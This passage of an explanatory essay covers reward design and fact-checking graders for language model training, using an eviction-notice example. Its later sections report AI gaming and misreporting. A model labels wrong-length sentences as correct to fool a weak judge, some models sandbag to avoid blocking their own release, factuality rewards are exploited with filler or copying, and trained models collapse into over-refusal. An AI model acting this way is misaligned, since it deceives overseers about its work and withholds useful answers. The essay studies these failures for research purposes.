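2. "Cruel" also evaluates, because calling someone cruel normally condemns them.
3. To separate the two, we would need a neutral description that covers exactly the same acts.
4. No such description exists, because people can't tell how the word applies to new cases unless they understand what is bad about cruelty.
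5. The factual part of "cruel" therefore can't be separated from the evaluation.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Putnam defends it by testing "causing deep suffering", the obvious candidate for the descriptive meaning of "cruel". Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone can also be cruel without causing any visible pain, for instance by luring a gifted young person into a life that wastes the gift.

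R. M. Hare held that words like "cruel" simply combine a description with an attitude. In 2009 Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offered a subtler version, probably the best reply to Putnam, in which the description can be left partly open. On their view, someone who calls an act cruel is saying that it is wrong because of some features of a general type, related to the suffering it inflicts, without listing those features. This answers Putnam's examples and keeps description and evaluation separate in theory. But it doesn't help a fact checker much, because somebody must judge which kinds of suffering make an act wrong before the checker knows what to look for.

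A cruder option is to replace the question of whether a reply is cruel with one that is much closer to a purely factual question, such as whether the reply mocks the tenant's fear of losing their home. Some cruel replies will pass this test, and the developer can estimate how many by having people judge a sample of replies for cruelty directly. "Misleading", "harmful" and "biased" are arguably thick terms as well, and most rubrics use similar substitutes for them, usually without checking the results against direct human judgments.

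### The cost of accepting a finding

The philosopher Richard Rudner went further still. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that even the plainest finding involves a value judgment:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
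4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

Rudner wrote that we would rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Marking a claim "supported" requires the same kind of judgment from a fact checker as accepting a hypothesis does from a scientist. Whether 93% confidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

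Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that a scientist's job is to say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than to accept or reject it. Other people can then decide how to act on that probability, given what they stand to lose. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, so no single decision to accept it as safe could suit both uses. A checker that follows this advice reports, say, a 93% probability that a claim is true and lets the developer set the threshold for accepting it.

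Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 93% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 93%, so the problem returns. Jeffrey replied, and this seems right, that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a second claim about one's own confidence.

The philosopher Heather Douglas raised a better objection in 2000. Scientists make many choices before they calculate any probability, such as whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour, and mistakes in those choices can also do harm. A fact checker likewise has to decide when to stop searching the lease for exceptions, and whether "you should have about a month" counts as a claim about the deadline. Jeffrey's proposal removes the largest value judgment from the checker's work but leaves some smaller ones. It also makes the checker easier to test, because about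 nine in ten of the claims it rates at 90% should turn out to be true.

### People judge features and rules differently

These arguments don't show how much difference the wording of a question makes in practice. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, measured it. They wrote four simple codes, each with three features, and anything with at least one of the features broke the code:

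- An office or school dress code barred high skin exposure, text or graphics, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy barred high sugar content, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- An apartment building's pet code barred dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- An online forum's guidelines barred threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

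One group judged only the features, without knowing about any rule. For example, they said whether a dog in a photo was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers then counted the dog as a violation if a participant said yes to any feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the dog broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people from each group labelled each one. Across all four codes and a further comparison group, 3,373 people took part.

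The verdicts derived from features were harsher under all four codes, although the two methods should have produced the same verdicts if people simply found facts and applied the rule. The share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" was higher by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and by less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Disagreement was greatest on borderline items, reaching 63% of the contested meals.

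Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference between derived and direct verdicts. To check whether people read "high skin exposure" differently once they know the setting is an office, they had a third group label features after learning the setting. This group's derived verdicts still differed from the direct ones. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference in a smaller sample. Nor did asking about the features before the verdict, as long as people knew the rule. This last result fits the evidence from jurors that changing the order of the questions does little by itself.

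The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments on new items. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people did not see one. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. These were small image and text classifiers, far weaker than current models, but a stronger model would probably reproduce its labels more faithfully, including their harshness.

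### Why a verdict may not follow from the findings

The problem in this experiment was in the findings, since the rule was mechanical and the logic that turned features into verdicts was valid. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they knew that a "yes" would count against somebody. Calling a medium-sized dog large is harmless in a description, but in a ruling it could lead to someone losing their pet. As Rudner would predict, people seem to have required stronger evidence for the same finding when an error mattered more, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

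Simple arithmetic may account for some of the gap. Suppose a dog has none of the three features, but 5% of people mistakenly answer "yes" to each question. If the mistakes are independent, about 14% of people will say yes at least once ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$), and a single yes counts as a violation under the rule. The direction of the effect depends on how the rule combines the answers. In the maid's defamation case it ran the other way, because she needed the right answer to all four questions to win.

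The arithmetic can't easily explain the whole effect, because people who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. That comparison is imperfect, since someone who had just said "no violation" would look inconsistent if they then ticked a feature.

A grading system that rejects any reply in which a checker finds an unsupported claim has the same structure as the pet code. It may well reject replies that the rule's writers would have accepted. Nobody has shown that LLM judges shift their findings as people do, but a checker trained on people's labels could still reproduce the resulting gap. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing any such system against direct judgments of whether the rule was broken.

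The researchers treat those direct judgments as the correct answers, which is open to question. If a school bans meals with a lot of fried food and people allow a plate of chips, they may be showing good sense or being too lenient. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. The experiment shows that derived and direct verdicts can differ even under a very simple rule. A developer who finds a similar gap still has to decide which set of verdicts to trust.

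### Models asked to predict and to decide

A grader can handle a mixed question more easily if it can separate what is likely from what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested models on this distinction with 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario described two people with identical qualifications who differed in race, sex, age or class. The models had to say who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it.

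The main score compares how often a model treated the two people equally under each question:

$$\text{separation} = \text{equal rate}_{\text{should}} - \text{equal rate}_{\text{likely}}$$

A high score means the model predicted unequal outcomes but recommended equal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14. Some scenarios included an instruction to pick one candidate, and without it GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.02. When the two people differed by race, Opus predicted different outcomes in 82% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 2%.

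GPT-5.5 predicted equal outcomes almost every time. Its normative views may have affected its factual answers, so that it treated discrimination as unlikely because it is wrong. Alternatively, it may have been cautious about predicting discrimination from a short description. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure whether the predictions were accurate. The score also depends on how the question is worded. In a simplified version of the prompts, deleting a single cue such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by as much as 0.46, so a developer who wants a factual finding should ask for one explicitly.

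The benchmark also shows where "biased" stops being a factual question. In the scenarios that forced a choice, every model favoured whichever candidate came first in the prompt. After the researchers averaged over both orders, the hiring choices leaned slightly towards the candidate from the disadvantaged group. A fact checker could measure both effects, but whether that lean is a bias depends on whether equally qualified people must always have equal chances or whether disadvantage may be used to break a tie. Bhargava and colleagues chose equal treatment as their target and acknowledge that it conflicts with other theories of fairness.

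### The criteria on which LLM judges disagree

If judgment is what remains after the facts are settled, LLM judges reading the same text should agree more about its visible features than about evaluations of it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) partly supports this prediction. Six LLM judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. Of the English replies, 300 gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 responded to requests involving violence, crime and similar dangers.

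The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives alpha for the English replies, with the raw percentage of matching answers in brackets.

| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
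|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

Alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Almost none of the advice replies were refusals, so a handful of disagreements lowered alpha for refusals to 0.40 even though the judges agreed 99.8% of the time. The low alpha for safety is more worrying because the judges' raw agreement was also lowest there. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. It applied a different standard to the same text,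 so more fact-checking would not have resolved this difference.

Factual and normative questions can't always be cleanly separated. Agreement on whether the advice replies contained a warning was barely better than chance, even though the question seems factual. When the researchers read some of one judge's answers, they found that it often overlooked missing warnings and that it took "explanation" to mean sometimes reasoning and sometimes supporting evidence. Clearer definitions could fix some of this, but to define safety, a developer would first have to decide whether a chatbot may estimate somebody's credit score at all. The judges were mostly small or older models, and the study measures only consistency because it had no correct answers to compare them with.

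Asking a factual question about people's opinions, such as what share of the public would call a reply safe, may not remove the remaining judgment. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to a question of this type. People estimated how many others would agree with each of 400 everyday moral rules, and the agreement among their estimates, measured by alpha, was −0.03. Agreement among the 11 language models was only slightly higher, at 0.11 to 0.16.

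A proper survey would measure people's views more reliably than a guess, but using the result to grade a response would still require a normative judgment. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their criticism of Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments that its developers described as purely descriptive. They argue that a system makes normative judgments once it uses such predictions to say what someone ought to do, whatever its training data describes. For example, a survey could establish that 80% of people think a curt reply to a frightened tenant is acceptable, but a developer who turns that figure into a passing grade has decided that the majority's view should count.

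## Reward systems with a separate fact checker

Once a developer has decided which questions about a reply are factual, a separate fact checker can answer them before another grader judges the reply's tone or usefulness. Most of these fact checkers assess one claim at a time.

### From a reply to a list of findings

Suppose Reply A tells the tenant: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your notice gives you 30 days to respond. If you miss that date, you may lose the chance to contest the eviction." A checker would handle it in four steps:

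1. It splits the reply into claims and drops anything nobody could verify, such as the sympathy. Two claims remain: that the notice allows 30 days, and that a tenant who misses the deadline may lose the chance to contest the eviction.
2. It finds evidence for each claim, in the notice for the first and in the state's eviction law for the second.
3. It labels the claims. The notice allows 10 days, so it contradicts the first claim, while the law supports the second.
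4. It passes the labels, with the passages behind them, to the part of the system that calculates the reward.

This approach became popular with FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore breaks a biography into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information, and reports the share that a source supports. SAFE followed in 2024 and covered other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own, turning "that date" into "the deadline on the notice", and drops claims irrelevant to the question.

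*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore, a later method also from 2024. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account when extracting them, so it needs no separate rewriting step. Its developers left out SAFE's relevance check because they thought it discarded too many verifiable claims.

If a reply contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $P = S/T$. Reply A scores 0.5, and a reply consisting only of "You have 10 days" scores 1. Because precision alone would favour very short replies, researchers also calculate recall, $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is roughly how many supported claims they expect a full answer to contain. They combine the two into a score called F1@K.

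### How RewardAgent compares two answers

Peng and colleagues built RewardAgent, which adds fact-checking to an ordinary reward model. A language model called the router is given short descriptions of two checks and first decides which ones a request needs. It should choose the factual check if an answer might contain claims about the world, and the instruction check if the user has set requirements such as a maximum length. A request for a 14-line poem would need only the instruction check. Skipping unnecessary checks saves money and removes some chances for error.

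The factual check covers only the points on which two answers differ. A language model lists the main contradictions between the answers and writes a search query for each one. The system then gathers evidence, either by searching Google or by prompting the model to answer from its training, and the model scores each answer's accuracy against that evidence. For the tenant's two replies, the contradiction would be 30 days versus 10 days, and one query might be enough.

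Checking only the differences avoids most of the searches that FActScore would need. But if both replies gave 30 days, the model would find no contradiction and the checker would miss the error. That may not matter when only choosing between the replies, since they are equally wrong about the deadline, but it matters more in training, where both should get a low reward.

The published prompt for the last step also gives the checker both answers in full, which is more than it needs, so their tone and length can still affect the accuracy scores. The prompt leaves out the user's message, so a developer would have to supply the eviction notice as evidence.

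For the instruction check, a language model picks out each measurable requirement and writes a short Python program to test it. For example, if a tenant asked for an answer in under 50 words, the program would count the words. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The check's score is the share of requirements that the answer meets.

Finally, RewardAgent adds everything up:

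$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{RM}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{RM}$ is the preference score from the base reward model, $A_x$ is the set of checks the router chose for request $x$, and $a_i$ is the score from check $i$. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ determine how much each part counts, and Peng and colleagues set them all to 1.

### How much the fact checker helped

Peng and colleagues used ArmoRM as the base reward model and built one version of RewardAgent around GPT-4o mini and another around Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The table shows how often each system chose the correct answer on RM-Bench's factual chat questions and on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another test of graders.

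| System | RM-Bench, styles match | RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, from memory | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardAgent, GPT-4o mini, with web search | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| RewardAgent, Llama 3 8B, from memory | 79.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| RewardAgent, Llama 3 8B, with web search | 76.0% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

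On the hard RM-Bench pairs, the GPT-4o mini version did far better than either ArmoRM or GPT-4o mini alone, but it still chose the wrong answer in about four pairs out of ten.

To find out where the gain came from, Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single score that GPT-4o mini gave directly to each answer. RewardAgent's RM-Bench average fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, so adding another model's score wasn't enough to produce the gain. The replacement removed both the search for evidence and the focus on where the two answers differed, and either could explain the drop. I suspect the focus mattered a good deal, since the original check's evidence came only from what GPT-4o mini had learned in training.

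Web search lowered most of the scores slightly, perhaps because it returned irrelevant or unreliable pages. The model may also have been able to answer many of the questions without searching. The tenant's notice is different because it would not be in any model's training data.

The router was also a weak point, especially with Llama 3 8B, which was evidently much better at checking facts than at deciding when to check them. When the researchers always ran the factual check on these factual tests, the RM-Bench average rose from 73.1% to 76.7% for GPT-4o mini and from 66.4% to 79.5% for Llama 3 8B.

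In a method called best-of-n, a model writes several answers and a grader picks one, which can improve answers without any training. Peng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o each write 32 answers to every question. RewardAgent picked better answers than ArmoRM on trivia and instruction-following tests, although the paper shows these gains only in graphs.

They also used both graders to train Zephyr 7B, another small model. Zephyr wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 requests, and each grader's highest- and lowest-rated answers to a request became a training pair. The researchers then trained Zephyr on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. This experiment used the version of RewardAgent built on Llama 3 8B.

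| Test | Before this training | Trained on ArmoRM's choices | Trained on RewardAgent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| MT-Bench, quality of conversation | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model worse at trivia. Training on RewardAgent's choices mainly avoided that loss and did not make the model much more knowledgeable, but it also did not lower the quality of conversation. RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the answers came from other models. It still led on trivia, but ArmoRM scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA (45.0 to 44.1).

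### Newer graders that search or run programs

RewardAgent follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas some newer graders learn when to search. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7B reward model to call search tools, read the results and then choose between two long answers. During training, the model was rewarded for using the right tools only if its final choice was also correct.

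On questions about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine, OpenReward chose the better answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools. However, the test was built the same way as OpenReward's training data. One model answered each question twice, with and without a reference document, and the researchers counted the answer written with the document as the better one. OpenReward could therefore have learned to recognise signs that the writer had a document. Training an older reward model on the same data, without search, raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 68.0%, so familiarity with the data probably explains part of OpenReward's result. On two outside tests, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a reward model that didn't search, but OpenReward needed only about 27,000 training examples, compared with 420,000 for the other model.

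In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5 choose a grading tool for each request. It could download a specialised reward model or write a program to check the answer. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a landlord delivered a notice on Tuesday. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, this method scored 90.4%, against 87.2% for the best single reward model. Training with RLAR raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 60.5% to 73.6% but lowered its open conversation score from 69.0 to 67.0.

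Other work improves the judgment at the end. An LLM judge normally returns its most likely score, such as 7 out of 10. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the result is 7.4. On recorded attempts at computer tasks, using a finer scale in this way raised accuracy at picking the successful attempt from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the judgment 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%, and averaging over three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with about 76% for one. A fact checker might gain something similar from repeated checks, but averaging can't correct an error the model makes every time.

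These results come from different tests, so they don't show which system would best check the facts in the tenant's replies. They do suggest that the largest improvements are on tasks that resemble a system's training data or have answers a program can test.

### Checker errors, missing evidence and cost

The fact checker VeriScore made more mistakes when it rejected claims than when it accepted them. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team each labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so about a third of the claims it counted against a model were true and supported. The researchers disagreed on 22% of the claims, so some of the difficulty lies in the task itself.

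Checkers wrongly reject some claims because they often treat a missing source as proof of an error. VeriScore gives the same label, "unsupported", to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The answers hadn't changed, so precision fell because of what the articles left out.

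Suppose a reply correctly tells the tenant that the local court closes at 3 p.m. on Fridays, but no web page mentions it. A checker with only two labels would penalise this useful information, and repeated penalties could train a model to state only well-documented facts. A third label, "no evidence found", would let the developer treat unverified claims differently from contradicted ones. *FARCA* (2026) instead weights each factual score by its reliability before averaging, so unreliable scores have less effect on training.

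Checkers can make mistakes even when they have the correct answer for comparison and don't need to find evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, collected such cases and identified more than 30 patterns of error. For example, if a question asks for a formula in its simplest form, a checker may accept an equivalent formula that the model hasn't simplified.

Checking every claim can also take a lot of computation. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, an untrained 8B model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, and VeriScore compared each claim with ten search results. If training samples eight answers per question, the checker would need to examine about 220 claims per question. A developer can reduce the computation by checking only disputed claims, as RewardAgent does, by using a small specialised checker, or by checking a fixed set of answers once before training. A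 fixed set becomes less representative of the model's answers as the model changes, although Amatya and colleagues found little difference between methods that trained on fixed answers and methods that kept generating new ones. The tenant's case needs less computation because the checker can settle the main claim with a single page.

### What models learn from a factuality reward

Models in training can learn to exploit a fact checker's weaknesses, just as they exploit a reward model's.

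Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods for making models more factual and used each one to train the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. None substantially improved on the original model in the shared tests, and two lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 18 and 25 percentage points. This shows that published gains may not carry over to another setup. It doesn't prove that the methods can't work, because the researchers trained the model only once with each method, often for less time than in the original papers.

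One of the five methods, FactGRPO, uses this reward:

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_{len}\log(1+S) + \lambda_{llm}\,J$$

As before, $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $J$ is an LLM judge's rating of the answer's relevance, and the two $\lambda$ values are weights. The released version sets $\lambda_{len}$ to zero, and the relevance term has little effect in practice, so the first term largely determines the reward.

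Under that term, Reply A to the tenant scores $1/3$, or 0.33, because it has one true claim and one false one. Reply B has one true claim and no false ones, so it scores $1/2$. Adding eight true sentences about the history of the state's housing courts to Reply A would raise its score to $9/11$, or 0.82, well above Reply B's, even though it would still give the tenant the wrong deadline.

Amatya and colleagues call such true but irrelevant statements "filler claims" and found that the FactGRPO reward rose with the number of them in a biography. This is a loophole in the reward, but their data don't show that training taught the model to use it. Filler appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The FactGRPO model also made fewer claims than the untrained one. Its training run was only a tenth as long as the original,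 and a model trained for longer might have exploited the loophole more.

FAITH, a method designed for questions with short reference answers, taught the model to give very short answers to everything. Its biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, yet they had the highest precision of any method before the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims. KnowRL, which also relies on reference answers, produced long biographies with a lower share of supported claims than the untrained model's.

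A model can also score well by copying. If a reply repeats the whole eviction notice word for word, the notice supports everything in it, but the tenant learns nothing new. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models can exploit rewards for faithfulness to sources in this way, and that common defences only lead them to a different exploit.

Researchers try to close these loopholes by rewarding more than accuracy. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a VeriScore reward with extra terms for detail and relevance, which discourage very short answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives separate rewards for whether an answer is relevant, whether its claims are verifiable, and whether they match the model's own reasoning. It also has the model state its confidence in each claim, and can remove doubtful claims before the user sees the answer. But an extra term helps only if it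 can change which answer scores highest. FactGRPO already had a relevance term, and it was too weak to offset the reward gained by adding filler.

### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A model should answer "I don't know" when it has no reliable information about a deadline. Many training schemes discourage this by treating that answer the same as a wrong one.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward schemes for questions with short, known answers. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the second gave 0.

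If a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, the expected reward for guessing is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when $2p - 1 > a$, where $a$ is the reward for "I don't know", or equivalently when $p > (1+a)/2$. With $a = -1$, the model should guess if it has any chance of being right. With $a = 0$, it should guess only if it is more likely right than wrong.

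Wei and colleagues tried four values of $a$. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a test in which the model could read retrieved documents. Some figures are calculated from their reported totals.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | above 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
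| −0.5 | above 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | above 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | above 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% correctly and 43.5% wrongly. Changing the reward for "I don't know" from −1 to 0 lowered correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by about 20. Raising it again to 0.5 lowered correct answers by a further 6.1 points but wrong answers by only 3.6.

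The training method helps explain how the model learns when to stop guessing. It samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is either wrong or "I don't know", the first scheme gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing from them, while the second scheme scores "I don't know" highest. When a group includes a correct answer, training tends to make "I don't know" less common. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 for "I don't know" declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model trained with −1 was wrong nearly every time.

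Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for "I don't know" is best. But they measure truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which assumes that "I don't know" is worth nothing. If it were worth half as much as a correct answer, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A tenant who hears "I can't tell from this, so call the court today" may well be that much better off than one who gets no useful answer. Deciding how much such an answer is worth is a normative judgment that the developer has to make before training starts.

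If the reward for declining is too high, a model may learn to refuse too often. KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering earns more on average than declining only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced it, models collapsed into refusing to answer if they were trained at the learning rate in the released code or without the preliminary training stage. The developers' own finished model declined most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and its score rose partly because the scoring excluded those refusals.

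### Confessions rewarded only for honesty

A fact checker examines a reply's claims about the world, but a developer may also want to know how the model behaved while writing it. The model might have guessed, ignored an instruction or cheated on a test. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such behavior in a second output, called a confession.

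After answering, the model receives a separate instruction to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it met each objective, and any uncertainties or difficult decisions. A separate reward model scores only how complete and honest the report is. This score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

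The separation is meant to remove the usual reason for hiding a failure. If one reward covered both outputs, admitting a mistake could lower the score for the answer, and training might teach the model not to admit mistakes. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to report itself.

The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Once the model has cheated, it can show exactly how, and a judge can easily confirm the admission. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time,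 confessing has a higher expected reward than attempting another deception with a 50% chance of success.

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge for both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter in a chef's voice, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that were the wrong length. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end they reported nearly all the model's failures.

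Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the chance that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess averaged 4.4%. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it can't be compared with a lie detector's miss rate unless we know how often the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour.

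Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to admit when its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. The main exception was a test of sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a high score that would have stopped its release.

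OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Most failures to confess happened when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that misread "10 days" as "30 days" would sincerely report that it had answered correctly, and only a checker that had the notice could catch the error. If the model had never found a deadline in the notice and made one up, a confession could reveal that it had guessed, even if the guess was right.

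The argument that honesty is easier works well for a cheat that leaves evidence, such as a false word count, but less well if the model can write "I followed every instruction" and the judge has no practical way to disprove it. More capable models may also get better at predicting which lies a judge will accept, and the experiments so far don't show whether honesty would still be the easier choice.

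OpenAI rewards the confession and the main answer separately, but the same model writes both, so training the confession can also change the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change the main answer, even to make it more honest.

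## Turning factual findings into a reward or a verdict

A fact checker can report that Reply A probably gives the tenant the wrong deadline, but training needs one number per reply. A rule has to combine the finding with the reply's other qualities, and two sensible-looking rules can rank the same replies in opposite orders.

Suppose a reward model gives the warm Reply A a preference score of 0.9 and the curt Reply B a score of 0.5. The fact checker gives A a 0.10 probability of being correct and B a 0.95 probability. B's probability is below 1 because a clause in the lease might change the deadline.

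### Three rules for the same two replies

A weighted sum, the rule that RewardAgent uses, adds the preference score to the findings:

$$r = \lambda \cdot \text{preference} + \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{finding}_i$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a single finding, Reply A scores $0.9 + 0.10w$ and Reply B scores $0.5 + 0.95w$. Reply A scores higher if $w$ is below about 0.47.

A gate rejects any reply that fails the factual test, whatever its other merits. If the developer requires a probability of at least 0.5, the gate rejects Reply A, while Reply B keeps its score of 0.5.

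An expected-value rule also takes into account how much harm an error would do:

$$EV = p\,v - (1-p)\,c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reply is correct, $v$ is what the reply is worth if it is correct, and $c$ is the loss from an error. The preference score can serve as $v$. If rejecting a reply is worth 0, the developer should accept it when $p$ is greater than $c/(v+c)$. For a reply worth 0.9, the threshold is 0.69 if $c$ is 2, but only 0.10 if $c$ is 0.1.

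| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 0.3$ | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 1$ | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Gate at 0.5 | Rejected | 0.50 |
| Expected value, error costs 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Expected value, error costs 2 | −1.71 | 0.38 |

With the lower penalty for error, Reply A is exactly at the threshold, so accepting it is as good as rejecting it. A penalty of 0.1 might suit a film recommendation, but it makes little sense for a deadline that someone could lose their home by missing.

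### Weighted sums and their exchange rates

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a weighted mixture as the usual form of reward for reasoning tasks, and advises that the term for a correct answer should usually dominate. A sum is attractive because it uses all the information. If the checker wrongly rejects one claim, the reply loses some points but can still score well.

But adding the scores lets warmth make up for a factual error. At $w = 0.3$, Reply A's extra warmth outweighs a deadline that is almost certainly wrong. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model's scores were ten times larger, $w$ would have to exceed 4.7 for Reply B to win, so setting every weight to 1 doesn't make the parts equally important.

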